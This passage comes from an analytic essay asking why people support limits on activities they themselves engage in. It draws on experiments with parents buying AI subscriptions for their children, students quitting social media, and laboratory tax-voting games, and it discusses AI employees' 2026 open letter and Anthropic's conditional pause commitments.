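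Another problem is that only 49.9% of parents correctly answered a question about how the prize worked, and the researchers excluded the rest. The question had three possible answers. If everyone who didn't understand the rule guessed at random, about a quarter of parents understood it and another quarter guessed correctly, so half of those who stayed may not have known that answering honestly was in their interest. Their confusion would make the dollar amounts less reliable. It is less likely to explain why the amounts rose with peer use, although confused parents could still have entered larger amounts in boxes labeled with higher peer use.

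### A warning about lost skills

Before they named their amounts, all the parents read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they are using it. A randomly chosen 482 parents also read a warning that, in a field experiment, high-school students who had learned with GPT scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. The warning was based on a study of nearly 1,000 Turkish students, which found that scores were 17% lower among those who had used unrestricted AI, which gives students the answers. A tutoring version that helped students solve problems themselves did little or no harm.

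The parents believed the warning. They guessed how AI had affected critical thinking in another study, and earned a dollar if their guess was within two points. Reading the warning lowered their guesses by about 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations. On average, parents who had not read it expected AI to improve students' scores, while those who had read it expected a decline.

Yet the warning reduced what they would pay by only 36 cents, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than about $2.50, or 11% of the average amount. Peer use also raised demand at the same rate in both groups.

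The researchers asked parents whether they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools and that students learn as they did before. Forty-four percent of the parents who had not read the warning said yes, compared with 57% of those who had. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues), the published version of the research, opens with the possibility that "most adopters would prefer a collective ban", but in this experiment a majority of parents preferred one only among those who had read the warning.

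In total, 458 parents wanted the ban even though their teenager used AI at least occasionally. These apparent non-abstaining supporters made up 46% of the sample and about nine in ten of those who wanted the ban. In the mask survey, only one in seven supporters of the mandate wore no mask.

The finding that a warning raises support for a ban without changing demand did not fully hold in a second experiment with 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. That experiment was nearly identical, except that nobody read about the short-term benefits of AI.

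| | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who read about AI's benefits | All | None |
| Average amount without the warning | $22.88 | $22.49 |
| Effect of the warning on that amount | −$0.36 | −$4.22 |
| Increase per ten points of peer use, without the warning | $1.83 | $2.09 |
| Increase per ten points of peer use, with the warning | $1.83 | $1.41 |

Here the warning reduced demand by 19%, with the largest reduction when peer use was high. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the effect as relatively muted, though larger than in the main experiment. They suggest that parents worry less about falling behind when nobody reminds them what AI can do for a child. Consistent with this, parents who read the warning responded more to peer use if they had also read about the benefits. But among parents who didn't read the warning, those who read about the benefits responded slightly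 less to peer use ($1.83 against $2.09), although that difference could be due to chance. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a press release from the German research group of one of the researchers, states that the warning had "virtually no effect" on parents' willingness to pay, which is accurate only for the main experiment.

### Why the warning should have lowered demand

In the equal-stakes model, someone who becomes more worried about an activity doesn't do less of it, because all the harm comes from other people. The warning to parents was about harm to the child who uses AI. In simplified form,

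willingness to pay = short-term advantage − long-term harm to one's own child.

If a parent comes to believe that the harm is $10 greater, she should offer $10 less. She might still let her child use AI, because the advantage could still outweigh the harm.

The working paper's formal model allows for a second effect. Skills may be worth more when other people have them too. If AI is eroding everyone's skills, losing her own may hurt a child less, which makes AI more attractive. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the two effects could cancel out. But either effect could be larger, so their model doesn't imply that demand will stay the same, even though they list this as one of its predictions.

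A simpler explanation is that the parents were deciding whether to upgrade their child's AI, not whether their child would use it. Nearly all the teenagers already used AI, mostly through free versions. A parent could believe the warning and still think the paid version would do no more damage than the free one. However, the researchers note that a subscription greatly increases how much people can use the chatbot, so a parent who believed the warning had at least some reason to offer less.

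Another possible explanation is that only the subscription question could cost a parent money. A mother who has just read that AI harms students loses nothing by agreeing that students shouldn't use it. If people like to express concern when they have nothing to lose, as Brennan and Lomasky would expect, the warning would raise support for the ban and leave demand for the subscription unchanged. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the restraint view, because the question about everyone's use was also the one where parents had nothing to lose. A school could separate them by showing the warning to half of its parents and then letting all of them cast a binding vote on its AI policy.

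### Why parents allow what they would ban

The researchers asked the 458 parents who wanted a ban but whose children used AI why they allowed it. The most common reason, given by 20%, was pressure from what others were doing. One wrote, "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers". These parents raised something like free riding unprompted, whereas hardly anyone mentioned it when Lusk asked Americans why people vote against eggs that they buy.

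Bursztyn and colleagues regard 20% as a minimum, since people don't always explain themselves fully. But the figure could also be too high. A research assistant sorted the answers by hand and included in the category a parent who thought a teenager should know how to use something so common. She may have been thinking more about her child's future job than about classmates' grades.

Other answers show that some of these parents were not really doing what they wanted to ban. Thirteen percent allowed AI only outside schoolwork, 11% said they didn't control their child's use, and 2% said the school required it. Without these three groups, the non-abstaining supporters fall from 46% of the sample to about a third. Another 13% allowed only limited or supervised use. Many of the rest gave an opinion, such as that AI makes students lazy, but didn't explain why their own child used it.

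In a separate question, 78% of all parents agreed that AI would help their child now but that they worried about its long-term impact. This conflict is mostly within one family, since a parent could feel it even if no other child used AI. But other families also seem to matter, because parents offered more when more teenagers used AI.

### Should support for a ban rise with peer use?

If parents want a ban because other children's AI use harms their own child, their support should presumably rise as more children use AI. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this twice, and support barely changed.

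In their third experiment, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for the ban was two points higher among those who imagined 80%, with a margin of error from 11 points lower to 16 points higher. In the fourth experiment, 674 American parents read that about 40% or about 80% of the teenagers in a survey sample from their state used AI. Both figures were true of the samples the researchers drew. Support was three points lower among parents who read the 80% figure, with a margin of error from 10 points lower to 4.5 points higher.

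The researchers considered whether other families' use of AI raised parents' demand because parents took it as a sign that AI is good. If so, other families' use should also have made parents less keen on a ban. It didn't, and it didn't significantly change how highly they rated Claude or how important they thought AI literacy would be. This supports the claim that parents were responding to pressure rather than inferring that AI is good.

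Whether the flat result also supports the restraint view depends on which version of that view we have in mind. In the equal-stakes model, a person who does as she likes gets 0.5 from her own activity and loses h times the share of others who are active. A total ban reduces both to zero, so she supports it only if

h × (share of others who are active) > 0.5.

For someone to support the ban, h must be above 2.5 when 20% are active, but only above 0.625 when 80% are. Anyone whose h lies between those figures should oppose the ban at 20% and support it at 80%.

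The answer is different in the office where employees would stop using an AI tool if enough colleagues stopped. When 20% use the tool, an employee refuses it and loses 0.6 by falling behind. When 80% use it, she uses it too and loses 1. A ban would bring her loss to zero in both cases, so she supports it in both. She would gain more from it at 80%, but a yes-or-no question can't measure that difference.

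So flat support counts against a pure free-rider structure and fits an assurance structure, but the tests were too weak for this to count for much. Parents in the fourth experiment already had ideas about how many teenagers used AI, and the two figures moved their estimates only 15 points apart. If a 15-point gap could raise support by as much as 4.5 points, a 60-point gap, like the one in the main experiment, could raise it by as much as 18. Some parents may also have ignored the figure and pictured the classroom they knew.

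### Would parents stop if others did?

One result from Bursztyn and colleagues' third experiment suggests an assurance structure, although they compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a parent would let her child use AI whatever the others did. At the end of the experiment, they asked parents how likely they would be to let their child use AI tools if no other children in the class did, and most said they would not allow it. Most also thought that a child who didn't use AI would be at a disadvantage compared with peers who did.

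If those answers are accurate, these parents would stop if the others stopped, and they don't want their child to be the only one with AI. The sample was small, though, and everyone in it had just read the warning. The question is also awkward to answer honestly, since a yes means admitting that you would give your child an advantage that no classmate had.

The amounts parents named in the main experiment suggest more temptation. If the trend continued in a straight line below 20%, the average parent would still give up about $14 for a subscription when no other teenager used AI. But this average includes parents who like AI and never wanted a ban, and the working paper doesn't report a separate average for the ban's supporters. Some parents may also have wanted the subscription for themselves, since the researchers couldn't ensure that the teenager would be the one using it.

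A school that wanted to restrict AI would need to know which account is right. If most parents only need to know that others will stop, a class could sign a pledge, mainly to show each family that the rest had signed. If parents would cheat, the school would need supervised exams or some other way to catch AI use. It might need these anyway, because teenagers do the homework, and some may want to be the only one in their class using a chatbot even if their parents would be happy for everyone to stop.

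### What students would pay to leave together

Unlike the experiments with parents, an earlier study of social media attached money to both the private choice and the collective one. In July 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks. They asked other students about Instagram that August and September. The final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

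The students chose between keeping their account and leaving it for various sums, until the researchers had narrowed down how much money each student needed to leave. They made these choices for leaving alone, for leaving after the researchers had asked all other participants at their university to leave, and for having all participants leave together. In the third situation, students could also give up money to have everyone leave.

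| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed after the others had been invited to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user therefore wanted $55 to quit by herself but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. She is $24 worse off using TikTok than she would be on a campus without it. If she quits by herself, she gives up another $55 of value and is $79 worse off. So she stays, although she would be happiest if nobody used it. She ranks these three outcomes in the same order as in the equal-stakes model.

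Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist. A trap arises only when other people's use makes life worse for those who don't use the product, as when a student without Instagram misses what her friends are talking about. Economists usually assume that people who don't buy a product are unaffected by it, so they treat a purchase as proof that the buyer benefits from the product's existence. In a trap, a purchase shows only that the buyer prefers having the product to being left out.

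The social media result fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the parents' result does. About seven in ten users still wanted payment to leave after the researchers had asked the others to leave, so most would not have left for free. But some of those asked might have stayed, and students also have friends elsewhere. If more people had left, more users might have done so without payment.

The study also comes closer than a poll to giving one person the deciding vote. In the collective round, the researchers said they would pick one student at random and apply that student's choice to all participants at the university. Someone who named an amount only to express a feeling could have had to pay it. This makes the expressive explanation less convincing, but the terms were more generous than those of a real ban. The researchers would pay each of the other students as much as they needed to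 leave, so nobody had to feel guilty about shutting down a friend's account.

The collective break was also unlikely, because the researchers would have had to recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and the company that supplied the sample had about 7% of undergraduates at these colleges on its panel. Students in the Instagram study still put the chance at about 45%, and those who gave it a higher chance valued the platform's existence even less.

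Students who answered the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them for everyone, so a general dislike of phone apps doesn't explain the results. But the students who took part probably liked social media less than most. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who joined.

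Results differed when users were asked, with no money involved, whether they preferred a world without the platform. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief on the study, that 60% of TikTok users would pay for a shared four-week break, but only 33% preferred a world without TikTok. The difference ran the other way among Instagram users, of whom 46% would pay for the break and 57% preferred a world without Instagram. The two questions differed in their stakes, the length of time and whether only the campus or the whole world would lose the platform, so the gaps have no obvious single cause.

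The brief also reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would pay to have it deactivated on campus. Including these non-users raises the average payment from $24 to $43. Like the people with no stake in the unequal-stakes model, they would give up no use of the app under a ban, but their willingness to pay shows that they wanted more than a free restriction on others.

Bursztyn and colleagues don't recommend a broad social media ban for adults, because many users benefit from the platforms. They prefer rules on design features that make non-users feel left out, and they see some promise in groups that agree to take breaks together. Some of them founded a company, Nomo, to organise such breaks, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Group breaks should suit students who would leave once their friends did, but would be less useful to someone who would still want $39 to leave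 even then.

### From homework to training runs

The study of parents ends by comparing families to companies and countries that adopt AI quickly for fear of falling behind. *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, also suggests that companies may overinvest for this reason. The comparison may be right, but no company or government took part in the experiments, so they don't show whether an AI developer would stop if its rivals did.

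We can learn something from parents about limits on AI use, which the supporter or her child would have to obey. Many parents want a rule against something their own family does, and at least some of them do it because other families do. An office worker who uses AI to keep up with her colleagues could be in much the same position.

A cap on large training runs would not give these parents what they want, because teenagers could still do their homework with existing models. The parent who said that her son needed to keep up would still need to pay for his chatbot, and his skills would be at as much risk as before. She might support the cap for other reasons, such as fear of what a more powerful system could do, but her answer about schools is not evidence that she does.

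New models could still make the race at school more expensive. Each time a better one comes out, a parent whose child has last year's version may feel that she has to upgrade. An early draft of the social media study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), reports a survey with a similar question about phones. Ninety-one percent of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new iPhone every other year instead of every year. They could have skipped a year themselves, but apparently many would prefer that Apple not release a phone that year. These customers want a company to develop its product more slowly, and Apple would have to obey the rule. However, their answers had no consequences for them, and delaying a phone by a year is a small loss compared with delaying a medical discovery by a year.

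The effect of the warning may carry over to limits on AI development better than the effect of peer use. Demand for the chatbot hardly fell in the main experiment, even though a parent can protect her child's skills by taking it away. People who fear future models can't protect themselves by giving up AI, so news about the dangers of training could increase support for a cap and change their own use of AI even less.

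## Do voters foresee how a rule changes other people's conduct?

On the restraint view, someone who enjoys an activity votes to limit it because she expects the limit to change what other people do. If she doesn't expect that, the same self-interest should make her vote no. In the equal-stakes model with h at 0.6, a limit of 0.4 leaves her better off only if more than half the population obeys it, so she should reject it if she expects fewer to obey.

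Pollsters rarely ask people what they expect a rule to do. Researchers have instead studied these expectations in laboratory games, where people play for real money and can choose to adopt rules that bind them. The researchers can also see how each person behaved before there was a rule, which pollsters usually can't.

### Paying for punishment

In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi put Japanese participants into groups of four. Each person decided how much money to give to the rest of the group, who gained more from a gift than it cost the giver. People could also pay into a fund for fining whoever gave least. Those who trusted others least gave less to the group but paid more towards the fines.

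Such a person closely resembles a non-abstaining supporter. She contributes little when nothing compels her to, yet she pays for a system that could fine her. She presumably expects the fines to make other people give more, since otherwise she would be wasting her money.

Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups in North America, and the main findings held. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese had, and they gave more when there were no fines. Yamagishi predicted that the two countries would also differ in how much people paid towards fines, but found no difference. If distrust makes people pay for fines, the Japanese should have paid more.

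Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. Their 84 participants played 30 rounds in populations of 12. In each round, a player had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a common project, which multiplied them by 1.6 and split the result equally among the group's members. In a group of 12, a player gets back only 0.13 of each token she contributes. She is therefore about 17 tokens better off keeping all 20 than contributing them, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

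The players then received another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, they could spend these to reward or punish one another, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. If six members each spent one token to punish a free rider, he lost 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute.

Most people avoided the group with sanctions at first. By the last round 93% had joined it, and its members contributed an average of 19.3 tokens out of 20, compared with 3.2 in the other group. They also earned more, 51 tokens against 42.

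Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The original findings met every criterion for replication in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and sanctions did not clearly raise earnings in Oxford or Warsaw.

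Caplan suggested testing whether people really want what a government provides by seeing whether they move to where it is offered. In these experiments people did move, with their own money at stake, but they didn't need foresight because they saw the average contributions and earnings in both groups before each choice. In a commentary on the original experiment, Henrich (2006) describes how people who pay attention to their more successful peers can end up in more cooperative groups. They can do this without understanding in advance why sanctions work, and the early reluctance to join the group with sanctions suggests that many participants didn't understand. Voters can sometimes learn from a neighbouring country in the same way, but no country has yet tried a cap on large training runs.

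### Obeying a rule because the group chose it

A fine can be too small to deter anybody. Someone who gains more by breaking a rule than she expects to pay in fines has a reason to break it, whether or not she voted for it.

*Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent* (Feld and Tyran, 2005) tested a non-deterrent fine in a game in which people contribute to a public good. The fine did not achieve compliance when the researchers imposed it, but far more participants complied when they had voted for it themselves. Feld and Tyran found that voting for the rule led people to expect cooperation, and that people tended to obey if they expected many others to.

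This result is hard to explain if all the players are free riders, but it makes sense if many of them are in something closer to an assurance game, where they are happy to contribute as long as others do. Learning that the group voted for the rule gives these players a reason to obey it.

Another possibility is that groups that vote for a rule contain more cooperative people to begin with. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman controlled for this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to penalise anyone who defected against a partner who cooperated. A computer decided at random whether to follow the vote or choose the rule itself. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same rule, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had chosen it. The rule increased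 cooperation more when it was chosen by vote.

The penalty in that experiment turned a free-rider game into an assurance game, in which each player did best by matching her partner. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, report that 46% of participants preferred the game without the penalty. They don't count this preference as a mistake, because someone could reasonably fear that both players would keep defecting.

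A class whose families vote for a rule against using AI for homework might therefore obey it better than a class whose school imposes the same rule. We have less reason to expect this from a cap on training runs, because citizens would choose the cap and AI developers would have to obey it. A parent who sees her neighbours vote for the homework rule may be reassured that their children will follow it, but a developer would learn nothing from citizens' votes about what its rivals will do.

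### Voting down a tax that would have helped

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster tested whether people would vote for a rule that was certain to make them better off when seeing the benefit required working out how others would react. They recruited 768 students from the University of California, Berkeley, and Brown University. In most versions of the experiment, the students first played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a different partner. They then played five more rounds of either the same game or a taxed version of it. In the main voting versions the students chose the game themselves, and in the control versions a computer chose it at random.

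These are a player's points in each case, at three points to the dollar:

| | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| She cooperates, her partner defects | 3 | 2 |
| She defects, her partner cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax takes one point from anyone who cooperates and four from anyone who defects, so every number in the second column is lower than the one beside it. But the tax also makes cooperating the better choice. Without it, a player gains two points by defecting, whatever her partner does (11 instead of 9, or 5 instead of 3). With it, she gains one point by cooperating (8 instead of 7, or 2 instead of 1).

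Suppose a voter and her partners have been defecting, so she has been getting 5 points a round. If she assumes the tax won't change anyone's conduct, she expects to get 1 point instead of 5 and votes against it. If she is a little more careful, she realises that she would cooperate once defecting cost her four points. But if she still assumes her partner will defect, she expects 2 points and votes no again. She votes yes only when she sees that the tax gives her partner the same reason to cooperate, because she then expects 8 points.

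She doesn't need to expect perfect cooperation. Let p be the chance that her partner cooperates without the tax and q the chance with it. If she plays her best action in each game, she expects

5 + 6p without the tax, and 2 + 6q with it.

The tax is better for her if it raises cooperation by more than 50 percentage points.

When the computer assigned the games at random, 92% of choices were cooperative with the tax and 16% without it. Among students who had voted, those who ended up with the tax earned 7.7 points a round, while those without it earned 5.9. Yet 54% of the voters voted for the game without the tax.

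Students underestimated how much the tax would change other people's behaviour. Those who started without it expected, on average, that it would raise cooperation by 35 points, less than half the true figure. Students who expected a smaller change were more likely to vote against the tax. Dal Bó and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate that about a third of students overlooked the change in their own behaviour.

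A dislike of taxes or of anything new can't easily explain the vote. In one version, students played the taxed game first and then voted on whether to leave it. The instructions called the change a subsidy and never mentioned a tax. Half of the students voted to leave, even though nearly everyone had been cooperating. They expected much of that cooperation to survive without the tax. In the groups that left, 58% of choices were still cooperative in the first round, but the average over five rounds was 36%.

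Brennan and Lomasky's theory doesn't help much either. In two versions, including the one with the subsidy, the computer picked one member of each group of six and followed that person's choice. Each student therefore had a one-in-six chance of deciding the outcome, far higher than any voter's chance in a real election. Even so, 53% rejected the tax in the version that began without it. Under majority rule 61% rejected it, but that difference could be due to chance.

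### Changing what voters expect

If wrong beliefs about other people cause the rejection, changing those beliefs should change votes. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment with 192 students. Each student would play the second half against a computer that copied the cooperation rates of earlier participants. The researchers also fixed each student's own moves in that half, so that she would defect without the tax and cooperate with it. She therefore had to predict only how often the computer would cooperate in each game.

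Before voting, half of the students saw results from earlier groups in which 50% of players had cooperated in both games. The other half saw results from groups in which 17% had cooperated without the tax and 83% with it. Both sets of figures were genuine. Of the students who saw no difference, 76% voted against the tax, compared with just under 42% of those who saw a large difference.

So beliefs about others affect votes, and the right evidence can produce a majority for the tax. But the 34-point gap overstates what honest information would achieve, because half of the students had seen results that made the tax look useless. Good evidence also didn't fully correct the error, since students who saw cooperation jump by 66 points still expected a rise of only 36 points on average.

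Experience with the tax also reduced opposition, which fell from 51% to 28% in a version with a new vote before each of the last five rounds. But nearly three-quarters of the students who still opposed the tax in the final vote had already played the taxed game, and most of these had seen the tax raise cooperation by enough to justify voting for it.

### Had the tax's supporters been defecting?

Most supporters of the tax had just defected. By the fifth round without a tax, only 15.5% of students were cooperating. In the versions that began without the tax, about 45% then voted for it. If the voters had behaved like the rest of the students, cooperators would make up only about a third of the tax's supporters even if all of them voted for it, so at least about two-thirds of supporters had just defected. They were non-abstaining supporters in the strict sense, since the tax would apply to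 them too and would begin in the next round.

Defectors did not necessarily like the tax more than cooperators did. When a single majority vote decided whether to have the tax, students who ended up with it had cooperated in 37% of their earlier rounds, compared with 31% for those who ended up without it. That gap could easily be due to chance, and comparing the outcomes of group votes hides some of the difference between individual supporters and opponents.

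In a newer experiment, reported in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) found that players who had cooperated more often expected more cooperation from others if nothing changed. Players with that expectation were more likely to vote against the tax. Perhaps people who cooperate assume that others will too and so see less need for a rule, while those who defect have a more accurate idea of what happens without one. The same assumption might explain why many people in the mask survey wore a mask but opposed a mandate, although some of them may simply have disliked being told what to do.

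In these experiments, conduct would be a poor test of sincerity, though critics tend to apply that test to people who support limits on things they still do themselves. Students who defected and then voted for the tax had usually understood the game, while those who defected and voted against it had usually underestimated how much the tax would change their partners' behavior.

### Newer studies

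Ghidoni and colleagues used the same payoffs with 120 participants, mostly students, in Valencia, and avoided words such as "tax" and "punishment". Opposition to the tax was 72.5%, higher than in the American experiment. The researchers suggest that this may be because the Americans attended two highly selective universities. Participants in Valencia underestimated cooperation under the tax and also overestimated cooperation without it by 17 points, despite having just played five rounds without the tax.

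The problem extends beyond students. *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy* (Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini, 2025) reports a policy-choice experiment with a representative sample of the British population. According to Ghidoni and colleagues' summary, most people again chose to keep the worse policy. Support for the better one was higher among people with greater cognitive ability and among those who thought other citizens would understand the reform and adjust to it. A voter can therefore understand a rule and still reject it because she doubts that other citizens understand it.

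Rather than try to correct people's pessimism, Ghidoni and colleagues designed a rule that would appeal to pessimists. It removed the taxes and moved eight points from a player who defected to a partner who cooperated:

| | No rule | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 9 |
| She cooperates, her partner defects | 3 | 11 |
| She defects, her partner cooperates | 11 | 3 |
| Both defect | 5 | 5 |

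A voter who thinks that she alone will cooperate expects 11 points under this rule, so she votes for it. A voter who expects everyone to cooperate also votes for it, because she expects 9 points rather than 5. Seventy percent of participants supported the rule, compared with 27.5% for the tax. Once it was in force, nearly everyone cooperated, so the prize that had attracted voters who expected to cooperate alone was rarely paid. Only 42% supported a version that kept the taxes and added a smaller prize, so removing the taxes probably accounted for part of the increase in support.

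Ghidoni and colleagues compare this to countries that move registered organ donors up the waiting list for transplants. Someone who expects few others to register has more reason to register herself. When many people register for that reason, the advantage shrinks but the supply of organs grows.

*Equilibrium Neglect and Political Feasibility* (Dreyfuss, 2026) reports a survey of people in six American metropolitan areas about congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using busy roads. Respondents underestimated how much the charge would reduce traffic, and the more pessimistic ones tended to oppose it strongly. People who dislike a charge may also convince themselves that it won't work, so this correlation is weaker evidence about causes than the laboratory experiments are.

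### From the laboratory to limits on AI

The closest parallel in AI would be a rule that directly costs its supporters something. Suppose a city put a surcharge on workplace AI tools to slow a race among employees to produce more. An office worker could see the surcharge on her bill, but to see the benefit she would have to realise that her colleagues would also use the tools less, and that she would then need them less to keep up. The laboratory evidence suggests that many people in her position would miss this and vote no.

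A cap on large training runs is different, because only developers would have to obey it. A citizen who expected it to change nothing would have little reason to support it, but she wouldn't see a bill either, so she would probably be indifferent. Voters also have to work out for themselves how people will respond to a tax, whereas the wording of a question about a ban implies that the activity will stop. That may be one reason bans do well in polls, and it means the votes against the tax don't show that voters would reject a cap.

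The same mistake could even make a cap too popular. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that voters may support rent control too much because they notice the lower rents and overlook the homes that nobody builds as a result. A cap's direct effect is that the companies it covers stop their largest runs. Leakage is an indirect effect and easier to miss. A voter who assumes that nobody else will change their behavior could expect more safety from the cap than it would bring.

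The experiments also made foresight easier than it would be in politics. The students compared two small tables with no time limit, and the same action was best for everyone. Nobody has such a table for AI, and voters disagree about whether the next model will do more harm than good. Dal Bó and colleagues think ordinary voters would probably do worse than their students in a more complex setting. They add that politicians and journalists might explain a policy's indirect effects or exploit people's failure to see them.

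Group size could matter too. A student had to predict one partner at a time from a group of six, and a single partner's change of mind was worth six points to her. A voter has to predict an average across thousands of employees or, for a cap, the response of a few companies whose plans are secret. She may also have better reasons for pessimism than the students had, because a government might not be able to detect a hidden training run. In the laboratory a computer collected the tax every time, so any student who expected defectors to carry on as before was wrong.

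## Do the developers who would be bound want to be bound?

A cap on large training runs would bind the companies that train frontier models and, through them, the employees who launch the runs. They are in the same position as the man without a mask, since they do what the rule would restrict. In 2026 many of them publicly asked for some way to slow AI development while continuing to develop it.

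### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

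The signers are asking for the means to slow down, which is well short of asking for a cap. The letter contains no threshold and no promise about what their own companies will do. A person could sign it and still oppose every limit proposed so far. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, commented that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and that he signed because a planned attempt would be better than a rushed one. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter's authors for separating preparation from action, because this let people sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature. We therefore can't tell from the number of signatures how many employees support a binding limit.

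In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the launch-day list, which shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter were anonymous. According to an estimate from that evening quoted by thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include people in sales and recruitment, so the share among those who train models may well be higher. Many of the employees who hadn't signed may not have heard of the letter yet.

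The signers included people with control over training, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI said the need to slow down would come "at some point in the future".

Seventy signers left comments, and many said that developers can't or won't stop unless others do. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. A free rider could have written either comment, and so could someone who would gladly stop once others did. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, seems closer to the second. He expects coordination to become possible once people at every lab, in China as well as the United States,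 see that the others also want to slow down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI was more worried about cheating and wanted any slowdown to be enforceable, so that countries outside it couldn't gain an advantage. Nobody wrote that they would break a limit if they could, but few people would write that in a comment that names their employer.

An employee who wants AI development to slow down can stop contributing to it by resigning. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed the letter and later left the company. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits his resignation with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream. Most signers stayed in their jobs. Geoff Penington of OpenAI commented that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder. If he stopped looking, OpenAI would presumably ask somebody else to do it.

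### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic once promised to pause unilaterally. It first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

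Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
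- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, even though that is the situation in which people most often worry about a race.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This goes further than the hockey players' argument, because a player who wore a helmet alone put only himself at a disadvantage, whereas Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the whole world less safe. If that is true, it answers the charges of both selfishness and inconsistency. It is also convenient for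 a company to believe, and any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument to keep going.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a dangerous level of capability could have forced Anthropic into very expensive precautions or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached that level. A company that enforces its own voluntary limit has a reason to interpret its measurements in its own favor.

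The second promise looks like an assurance structure with a demanding condition, since a single careless competitor can release Anthropic from it. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four will meet it only 41% of the time. By contrast, the office workers who wanted a ban on an AI tool could tolerate a fifth of their colleagues breaking it. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. A free rider could safely make the same promise if it expected the condition never to hold.

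### "We must slow the pace"

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause AI development together, according to Quartz (2026). By September its chief executive, Amodei (2026), had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer and that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

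He proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. Second, developers in the United States and other democracies would coordinate their pace. Third, there would eventually be some coordination with other countries, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators may discover that a company is being reckless, but their presence doesn't by itself slow development.

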